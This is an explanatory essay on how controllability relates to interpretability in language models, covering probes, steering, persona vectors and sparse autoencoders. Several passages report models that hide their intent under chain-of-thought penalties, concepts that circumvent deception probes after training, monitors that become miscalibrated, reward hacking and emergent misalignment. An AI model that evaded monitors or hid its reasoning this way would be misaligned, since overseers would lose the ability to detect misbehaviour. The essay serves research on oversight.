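# Arguments that controllability and interpretability reinforce each other in AI models

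## The two claims and how to test them

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developers write the training procedure, but not what the network learns from it. This creates two research problems, controllability and interpretability. Controllability is how reliably people can make a model behave as intended, by training it or by intervening while it runs. Interpretability is how well people can find out what the model represents and computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents studying a model's internals as a way to both control and understand it better.

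Some researchers and commentators hold the trade-off claim, that making a model easier to control makes its workings harder to read and study. Others hold that control and interpretability mostly reinforce each other. The two camps argue over the same few tools.

### Activations, probes, steering and post-training

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Many concepts, such as whether a request is harmful, correspond to directions in that space, and activations shift along a concept's direction when the concept is present. The simplest way to estimate this direction is to take the average activation of texts with the concept and subtract the average activation of texts without it. Researchers call the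 result a difference of means.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, a good score shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it.

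Steering uses a direction to change a model's behavior. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) writes this as replacing an activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. Steering happens while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Post-training, which follows pretraining and shapes a model's behavior through examples, preferences or rewards, does change the weights. Most of the disagreement is about post-training, because changing a model's weights can also change how it stores a concept.

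### The trade-off claim

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) states the claim most bluntly in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers inspect M with a technique T. He argues that developers should train only on X, never on M or T, because they use T to detect misbehavior.

Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a deception probe fires. The penalty shrinks equally whether the model stops deceiving or goes on deceiving with activations that the probe does not flag. As Eliezer Yudkowsky put it in 2022, in a line that Mowshowitz quotes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." There is evidence of a similar effect in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts"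 left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent. Even *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends research in this area with caveats, grants that this kind of training deserves its bad reputation.

Mowshowitz applies the prohibition broadly. He does not expect updating the detector as the model changes to help. He also thinks that using a monitor's findings in any way that affects a model adds some of the same pressure, even if developers only fix the loopholes the monitor caught.

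A more moderate version treats interpretability as a held-out test set, with developers training on behaviour and reserving interpretability tools for auditing. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, considers this the strongest concern about the research he defends. He answers that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether applying it to internals is worse than applying it to outputs is an open empirical question. One commenter objected that developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning text and then the activations, whereas developers who train on the activations have nothing further upstream to check. A reply in the same thread said that "internals" covers many things, and that nonlinear probes might still work where linear ones fail. This seems logically sound to me, but it helps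 only if somebody measures which detectors still work.

The other reason for expecting a trade-off is that suppressing a behaviour removes what researchers would have studied. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Daniel Kokotajlo says the main benefit of leaving the reasoning text untrained is scientific, because researchers can compare what a developer trained for with the cognition that resulted. Mowshowitz regards visible reward hacking (scoring well through a loophole instead of doing the task) as a fortunate symptom, because people can observe it. This reason is broader than the worry about evading detectors, since it also applies to ordinary training on outputs. It is also weaker, since developers can keep a copy of the earlier model and study that, though what they learn may not carry over to the later one. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training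 on outputs alone can also make the written reasoning less informative.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a toy model whose activations have only two entries, and four texts, two of them harmful.

| Text | Activation before training | Activation after training |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (2, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| B (harmful) | (2, −1) | (−3, 2) |
| C (harmless) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| D (harmless) | (−2, −1) | (−3, −2) |

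Before training, the first number represents the concept. A probe that flags any text whose first number is above zero classifies all four texts correctly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Activations average (2, 0) for the harmful texts and (−2, 0) for the harmless ones, so the difference of means is (4, 0). Steering also works. Subtracting (4, 0) from A's activation gives (−2, 1), which is C's activation, so every later layer processes A as it would process C.

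Now the developers penalise the model whenever this probe flags a text, while the rest of the training still rewards something that depends on telling harmful texts from harmless ones. The concept moves to the second axis. The original probe, fitted before the training run, now flags nothing. It also ranks texts no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5, because it gets one of the four harmful–harmless pairs right, gets one wrong and ties on two. A probe refitted on the new activations flags any text whose second number is above zero and scores 1.0 again. The old steering vector also stops working, because subtracting (4, 0) no longer changes the number that carries the concept.

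Training can move a concept to a new direction instead of dropping it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a two-layer linear model. An encoder produces the activation, a fixed projection P deletes the concept's original direction, and a linear head with weights w predicts from what remains. Let β be the weight that the best linear predictor would give the concept. Right after the deletion, gradient descent starts to write the concept back along Pw, the direction the head already uses, at a rate of about ‖Pw‖β, so the concept returns faster when it helps more with the task. In the paper's simulation, the correlation between the concept and the head's input rose from 0.02 to 0.61. The paper calls this "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation" because the process requires no intent to conceal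 anything.

### Four arguments against the trade-off, and three questions

The opposing view rests on four arguments:

- Reading a model's internals gives people a means of control; Goodfire, a company that develops technology for steering training, calls interpretability the key to shaping what a model learns without fighting gradient descent.
- Legible representations are easier to steer, because a concept that lies cleanly along one direction is one that people can both detect and push.
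- Safety training changes little inside the model, so most of what researchers could read before it they can still read afterwards.
- Designs built to be controllable are easier to inspect, because their developers put the structure there and need not hope to recover it later.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) cites two findings by others that are relevant to the argument about safety training. The first is that safety training can concentrate on the first few words of an answer, and the second is that a single direction can govern whether a model refuses.

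These arguments address three questions that debates on the subject tend to conflate: whether reading a model's internals helps control it, whether the same internal structure serves both reading and control, and whether an act of control harms later reading.

Early evidence is mixed on whether interpreting a model helps people control it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to change the outputs of four language models with four interpretability methods. The interventions worked, but unevenly across concepts and models, and they often made the outputs so much less coherent that plain prompting did better. This is disappointing for anyone who wants to use interpretability to control models, but it doesn't address whether controlling a model makes it harder to interpret.

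A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one for steering. Suppose a concept shifts activations along the first of two axes, (1, 0), while the length of the text pushes both coordinates up or down together. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. Fel and colleagues draw the same distinction between a difference of means, which estimates how activations change with the concept, and a probe, which may use another direction because it detects the concept better.

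Only the question about later reading tests the trade-off directly. In the worked example, reading helped control and a single direction worked perfectly for both, but training against that direction still ruined the original probe. Successful steering is therefore compatible with the trade-off claim. Evidence against the claim would have to show that, after a control measure is applied, people can still read what they could read before.

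### Five levels of monitoring

Such a comparison needs a definition of "still read". Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property or behaviour from a model's activations or written reasoning, and the answer depends on the detector. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each of which keeps less of the original monitor:

1. The original probe, unchanged.
2. A refitted linear probe at the same layer.
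3. A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. A probe at another layer of the same model.
5. A different model, which evaluates the input or the output.

The worked example fails at level 1 and passes at level 2. A case that needs level 3 has harmful texts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, but a nonlinear probe can, because the product of the two numbers is 1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one. Fel and colleagues produced this kind of code in a small simulated network by repeatedly finding the concept's current direction and deleting it. When deletions were ten or fewer steps apart, a linear probe recovered almost nothing of the concept (R² of at most 0.014, where 1 is perfect), while a nonlinear probe recovered nearly all of it (0.99). When they were at least twenty steps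 apart, a linear probe still recovered most of it (0.90 to 0.93). This was one run of a toy network, but it fits Nanda's guess that constantly retrained probes endanger later reading more than frozen ones do.

At level 4, the concept may be unreadable where the developers intervened but readable further up. At level 5, a second model that judges the text can catch bad behaviour, but its success does not show that anyone can read the concept inside the first model.

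A vision experiment by Fel and colleagues shows how much the levels can differ. They trained a model to classify birds and used LEACE, which equalises the average activations with and without a concept, to erase the photo's background at one layer. At that layer the original linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted one 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers both linear probes worked again. A researcher could therefore report that the background is "still monitorable" or that it is not, depending on which probe and layer they tested. The same ambiguity affects language models. Libon and colleagues conclude that their training preserves oversight because freshly trained probes still work, but when Fel and colleagues revisited that setting, they found that the original probe had become unreliable.

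The gap between levels 1 and 2 matters in practice because a developer who doesn't know that the original probe has failed will take the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. But the control measure isn't necessarily the cause of a failure at level 1. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that a simple linear realignment, fitted without labels, restored it in all nine cases. Under a different training objective, newly trained probes also lost accuracy, which the paper interprets as a sign that the information itself was gone. A fair test therefore needs both a refitted probe and a comparison run without the control measure.

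Refitting also has a weakness, since it changes the detector along with the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared an original and a refitted truth probe that both scored 1.000 on validation trials involving an ally. On the same trials with a rival, the original scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A pass at level 2 is much stronger evidence when the test includes situations unlike those in the refitting data.

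## Persona vectors: one direction used both to detect a trait and to change it

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and used the same vector to detect a trait, to strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, to flag training data that would teach it, and to stop the model from learning it during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Other groups later tested all four uses, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two openly available models with about seven and eight billion parameters.

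### From a description to a direction

The method starts with a written description of the trait. The definition of evil in *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, begins with "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". Researchers then write some instructions to show the trait and others to avoid it, and ask the model the same questions under both. A second model, the judge, scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B, kept only the pairs of answers in which the altruistic one scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored below 50.

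The persona vector v is the difference of means between the two sets of answers, with each activation h averaged over a whole answer at one layer. Steering adds αv to h in the usual way. Researchers can also use v to measure the trait, by projecting an activation onto it:

reading = h · v / ‖v‖

Suppose that answers with the trait average (3, 1) and answers without it average (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). An answer at (2.5, 4) has a reading of 2.5. Steering with α = −1 moves it to (0.5, 4), with a reading of 0.5.

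Steering always changes the reading at the steered layer by α‖v‖, whether or not the model behaves differently, so only the model's behaviour can show whether steering worked. If developers steer every text by the same amount, the vector still ranks a fixed set of texts in the same order at that layer, and its AUROC doesn't change. Constant run-time steering is therefore the easiest case for the view that controlling a trait doesn't impair detecting it, although later layers may process the shifted activations differently.

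Safety training can block the standard way of finding a trait's direction without removing the direction from the model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model refused to write the evil answers, so they had nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still recovered the trait in the original model, and the remaining refusals appeared in its chain of thought.

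### Watching for a trait and steering it at run time

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used persona vectors to examine how fine-tuning had changed a model. They trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, asked each version 50 neutral questions, and measured how far its activations had moved along eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved most, and they moved further as the training answers got worse. Behaviour also changed. Among versions trained on wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Persona vectors could therefore detect a change in character even when the questions were unrelated to it.

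*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests, as future work, that a similar measurement using a projection could show in real time when a deployed model drifts from its usual character.

Run-time steering works well for some traits and barely at all for others. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits, using a judge to score how strongly a model expressed each one from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. Twenty-eight traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering increased hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy the most. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for understanding how a model's behaviours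 are organised than for controlling them.

Subtracting a vector can be very effective at reducing a trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models that initially showed these traits only moderately, at 4% to 34%. Trait expression fell below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that it dropped to 40% when the hallucination vector was subtracted from Llama at the strongest setting.

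### Flagging training data

A persona vector can also show which training examples are likely to teach a trait. The score that Chen and colleagues proposed, the projection difference, compares the answer in the training data with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

score = v · (activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer)

Subtracting the score of the model's own answer matters because an example can only teach the model something it doesn't already do. A sycophantic training answer scores about zero after the subtraction if the model's own answer is just as sycophantic.

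Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this score independently. They took four datasets, half harmless and half containing material such as bad medical advice or insecure code, ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the models. They compared the score with influence functions, a standard but slow way of estimating how each example changes a model. The projection difference performed about as well in many settings and took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161. Their own method, which combines a concept direction with influence functions, performed best but was no faster than influence functions. They also show that the projection difference roughly approximates this method, which helps explain why such a simple score works.

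The score doesn't always reflect how much misalignment a dataset will cause, though. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model the same false facts in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the fact, and the other described a world in which the fact was true. The first produced more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, apparently because the model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one. Persona vectors flagged both datasets as dishonest, whereas two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. But the vectors gave both datasets similar scores, so developers could not use them to tell which was more dangerous.

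### Steering during fine-tuning

The least intuitive use is preventative steering. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would teach that trait, then remove the vector after training. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, call the strength of this steering ε.

A one-variable model shows why this can work. Let h be the amount of the trait in the activation, starting at 0, and suppose the data's target value is 3, so the loss is (h + ε − 3)².

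| Steering during training | What training does | h after the vector is gone |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | raises h to meet the data | 3 |
| ε = 3 | nothing, because the vector supplies it all | 0 |
| ε = 5 | lowers h, because the vector supplies too much | −2 |
| ε = −2 | raises h further to compensate | 5 |

The last row explains why subtracting a bad trait during training can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another paper's experiment in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. The experiment used one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the toy model does predict an increase.

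*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a related explanation for a method that uses words instead of a vector. If the training prompt asks for the bad trait, the model's responses are already closer to the training data, so training pushes the model less to adopt the trait in general. Anthropic's alignment blog says preventative steering can be seen as a variant of this method.

Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts and preventative steering differ in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers and measured the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which training would push the activations. The cosine was 0.012 with no defence, 0.002 with inoculation prompts and −0.021 with preventative steering. The prompts nearly cancelled the push towards evil, while steering reversed it, as in the third row of the table. The loss also fits this account. It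 was lowest at ε = 0.75 and had risen above its undefended level by ε = 2.

The defence got stronger as ε increased. An undefended model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, compared with 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. Vectors of the same length that pointed in a random direction or towards sycophancy had almost no effect at ε = 2, so the direction matters. But the method also blocks some harmless learning. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil answers in capital letters, the undefended model used capitals for 99.4% of its text, while the model trained at ε = 2 used them for only 50.8%.

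### The cost in general ability

Chen and Arditi compared the two kinds of steering in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it more likely to make things up. Then they used each method to bring hallucination back to its original level.

| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
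| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then run-time steering | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Run-time steering also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved them. One likely reason is that preventative steering applies the vector only during training, when the weights adapt to it, but run-time steering disturbs every answer the model gives.

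This is good evidence that preventative steering has smaller side effects, though it comes from two of the method's inventors and covers one model and one task. Grant and colleagues had less success with the same trait and model, lowering hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. They steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, and the training data also differed.

### A handle is not yet an explanation

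If adding a vector makes a model sycophantic, it's tempting to conclude that the model itself uses that direction to decide how much to flatter people. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, explain why this doesn't follow. They sort claims into three levels and use refusal as an example:

- **Association:** activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses. This is all that a probe's score can show.
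- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a specific change would have made it refuse. This needs still stronger evidence and doesn't automatically carry over to other prompts.

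A persona vector usually comes with evidence of the first two kinds, so people can use it to change the model's behaviour. To also call it an explanation, researchers would need to rule out other directions that fit the same results.

Many different vectors may steer the same trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that geometrically different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, even though steering reliably works. If the later layers ignore the second number in an activation, for example, adding (2, 0) has the same effect as adding (2, 5). But the two vectors work very differently as detectors. A text with activation (0, 4) has a reading of 0 along the first and about 3.7 along the second. Successful steering therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector is a good monitor.

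Grant and colleagues ran a more direct test, at least of how a model acquires a trait. They edited the training signal along the evil direction instead of adding a vector. Forcing the signal to push against evil cut the trait score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil while the model trained on normal data raised the score from 0.0 to 97.7, but also badly damaged coherence. So the direction does influence what the model learns. But when they deleted the signal along that direction, the score still reached 89.6, so the model could become evil without any direct push along the evil vector.

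Chen and colleagues' method names each vector after the trait the prompts asked for, but the examples used to build the vector may cover only part of that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted evil answers into four types from psychology: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and sadism. Few answers involved a wounded ego or an ideal. A vector built from those answers might fail to detect a model that would hurt people for the greater good, which is arguably the kind of evil that AI developers should worry about most.

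The vectors' effects also overlap unevenly. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, training with the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but training with the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" school of interpretability research that judges a method by how well it does on measurable tasks and doesn't require it to explain the model. This is a reasonable defence of persona vectors as tools. It supports the argument that reading a model's internals helps people control it, but it means giving up the stronger claim that control proves they have understood it.

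### Side effects on other behaviours

Developers who pull a handle without knowing what else it is attached to should expect surprises. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured them for five steering methods on three models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the models to be more willing to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then tested behaviours they hadn't meant to change. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the typical size of those unintended changes:

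entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The entanglement measure squares each change, so improvements count as much as harms. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, along with moral and political judgments. Some effects would have been very hard to guess. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

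Because reasoning stays stable under steering, a developer who checks only a general ability test could easily miss the side effects. Preventative steering has the same problem. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with it, MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, while the models' responses to harmful requests changed a great deal. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, while hallucination stayed at 70% or above.

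That effect is welcome but unintended, and much of it may be the vector undoing damage from the fine-tuning data. The sycophancy vector instead raised the success rate of attacks on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, and in a larger Qwen model it raised compliance with unsafe requests on another test from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Why strong steering lowers quality

Steering too hard makes a model incoherent. To study this, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates preference, the model's leaning towards a concept, from utility, its ability to produce a sensible answer at all. The paper measures the probability the model gives to each of two matched answers to a question, one with the concept and one without.

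Suppose these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. Preference is log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1. Utility depends on the total, 0.4, and equals log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference for the concept doubles to 2.2, but utility falls to −2.2. The probability of the model giving some other answer has risen from 0.6 to 0.9, and many of those answers may be nonsense.

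In Xu and colleagues' experiments, preference first rose in proportion to the steering strength and then flattened out, while utility peaked near zero steering and fell in both directions. They suggest that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that strong steering pushes them outside it, where later layers can't process them reliably. Curves based on this idea fit the data closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. The fit supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the curves have several adjustable parameters and another cause could produce the same shape. Changes to the weights produced the same pattern, so the problem isn't limited to steering with vectors.

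### Replies from defenders

Researchers who favour steering mostly accept these side effects and try to reduce them. The most promising idea is to steer only when necessary. *FineSteer* (2026) checks whether a request needs steering and, if so, builds a vector to suit it, leaving ordinary requests unsteered. Siu and colleagues tested an earlier form of conditional steering. For harmfulness, it was as effective as their strongest setting, with much smaller side effects. It did poorly for bias, probably because prompts about bias look like ordinary prompts, so steering was triggered too often.

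*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) describes a way to protect particular behaviours during steering. Developers find a vector for a behaviour they want to keep, such as refusing harmful requests, and remove the steering vector's component in that direction. This protects only the behaviours they think to list, and few developers trying to reduce hallucination would have thought to list political opinions.

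Xu and colleagues instead train the vector to favour the concept while keeping both matched answers likely. On a benchmark that combines concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, steering vectors trained this way scored 1.65 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.56 for the next best method. In Qwen2.5-7B they scored only slightly higher, at 1.65 compared with 1.64.

These replies make persona vectors better controls. Whether the vectors remain good monitors is a separate question.

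### Can the vector still read a model it helped to train?

Preventative steering never penalises the model for a high reading, so it isn't the kind of training that Mowshowitz wants to forbid. But it still uses the persona vector to shape the weights, and in the toy model it can push the activation below its starting value. Grant and colleagues measured something similar in a real model. They trained versions of it on evil data, removed the defences, and compared each version's average position along the original evil vector with that of the model before fine-tuning.

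| Training on evil data | Evil score (0–100) | Shift along the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | −7.0 |

The last two models behave about equally badly, but their readings moved in opposite directions. Someone relying on the original vector would conclude that preventative steering had made the model *less* evil than before it was trained on the data, even though it still scored about a third of the maximum for evil. With inoculation prompting, the reading at least moved in the right direction.

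This is a drawback of using the same direction for control and monitoring, and it supports a modest version of the trade-off claim. It is a failure of calibration at the first of Fel and colleagues' five levels, where the monitor stays unchanged. The vector may still rank evil answers above harmless ones within the trained model, and a new vector extracted from that model may work. A developer who uses preventative steering should extract a new vector afterwards and check it against the model's behaviour before trusting readings from either vector.

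## Do more readable features steer better?

To build a persona vector, researchers name a trait and then look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder instead finds thousands of directions first, and a language model or a person then works out what each one means. Some of these directions are easy to describe and others aren't, which allows a fairly clean test of the argument that legible representations are easier to steer. If the argument is right, the directions people can describe best should also change behaviour most reliably.

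### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that the model packs unrelated concepts into the same numbers because they rarely occur together. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to unpack them. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

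h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own column in W_D, which is a direction in activation space with length 1. Researchers feed the autoencoder activations from ordinary text and adjust its weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second penalises the sum of all the feature strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

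Suppose a dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the activation (3, 4) perfectly at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can do so alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If activations along (0.6, 0.8) are common, training will tend to give that direction its own feature. Researchers hope that directions like this correspond to concepts, but the loss has no term for whether a person can understand a feature or whether the feature affects what the model writes.

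To label a feature, researchers show a judge model some passages that activate it, and the judge writes a description, such as "mentions of cake". The judge then uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score. A high score means only that the description explains what activates the feature.

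To steer with a feature, researchers add αmv instead of the usual αv, where v is the feature's decoder direction and m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its highest recorded strength. If the cake feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a highest strength of 10, then setting α = 0.5 adds the vector (3, 4).

A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, while its decoder direction determines what steering with it adds to the model's activations. The label describes only when the feature fires, so a more readable feature may be a good detector without being a better steering direction.

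### Ninety autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of five architectures, six sparsity levels and three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B). Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features and was trained on activations from a layer near the middle of its model. The sparsest used about 50 features per token (a word or piece of a word) and the densest about 820.

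For readability, they used the interpretability score from SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, on 1,000 features per autoencoder. For steering, they drew 100 of those features at random and used AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. AxBench steers a model while it answers ordinary instructions, and a judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it's fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

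steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any question makes the overall score zero, so a model gets zero if it writes fluently about cake but ignores the user's question. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths, used five instructions to pick the best one, and scored it on five others.

To compare the two measures they used Kendall's rank coefficient. It takes every possible pair of autoencoders and checks whether the more readable one also steers better:

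τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Here is an invented example with four autoencoders.

| Autoencoder | Interpretability score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.10 |

A, B, C and D form six pairs. A is more readable than B but steers worse, and the same is true of C relative to D. In the other four pairs, the more readable one steers better, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. It would be 1 if the two rankings matched, −1 if one reversed the other, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

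The coefficient across the 4,005 pairs of the 90 autoencoders was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more readable autoencoder was also the better steerer in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association is real, but a developer who chose between two autoencoders by readability alone would pick the worse steerer about a third of the time.

The association also varied with sparsity, model and architecture. It was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and −0.22 among those with about 520 active features, but each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders, so the negative figure could easily be noise. The association was stronger in Qwen (0.46) than in Gemma-2-2B (0.22). It was positive for four of the five architectures and negative for the fifth, Gated (−0.20).

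Wang and colleagues also averaged the coefficients for groups of autoencoders with the same sparsity. This average was only 0.17, and its interval included zero. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the overall association, if autoencoders that use fewer features are both easier to read and better at steering. In that case, readability would indicate a good autoencoder without causing it to steer well.

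The study has two further limitations. First, some agreement between readability and steering is built into the test, because the judge checks a steered answer against a concept taken from the feature's own label. A feature with a wrong label fails the steering test even when it changes the model's output in some other consistent way. Second, the study compares whole autoencoders by their average scores, so it doesn't show whether the features with the best labels within one autoencoder are the best ones to steer with, which is what a developer choosing a feature would want to know.

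Still, if making representations more readable made steering worse, the coefficient should have been negative, and it wasn't. The study therefore mildly supports the view that readability and steering go together, and it doesn't support the view that they conflict.

### Picking features by what they do to the output

More discouragingly, all of these features steered badly. The average score out of 2 was 0.133 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.171 in Qwen and 0.142 in Gemma-2-9B. The vectors that Xu and colleagues trained specifically for steering scored far higher, at 1.65 in Gemma-2-9B on the same kind of scale, though the exact ratio means little because the concepts differed.

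Wu and colleagues had already found, when they introduced AxBench, that both prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than sparse autoencoder features did. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on interpretability research, connects this result to a wider complaint that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple ones.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in 2025 with *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*. They proposed selecting features by an output score, which measures each feature's causal effect on what the model writes. On their view, AxBench tested sparse autoencoders unfairly because it included many features that respond to a concept in the input but have little influence on the output.

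Wang and colleagues tested this reply and added their own selection method. They strengthen one feature and measure how much this changes the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens, particularly how concentrated those probabilities are. A feature that fires reliably on cake but doesn't change these probabilities scores near zero. They then rank features by the size of the change, in either direction, and keep the group that steers best for each autoencoder.

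| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in next-token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods helped a lot, and the new one at least doubled the original score in every model. Wang and colleagues report that it improves on the output score by 52.5%, but the averages in the table imply about 30%. Keeping only the best-performing group for each autoencoder probably inflates the results too. Even so, Arad and colleagues were right that the choice of features matters. Strikingly, the better method ignores the feature's label and measures only how much the feature moves the output, not what it moves the output towards.

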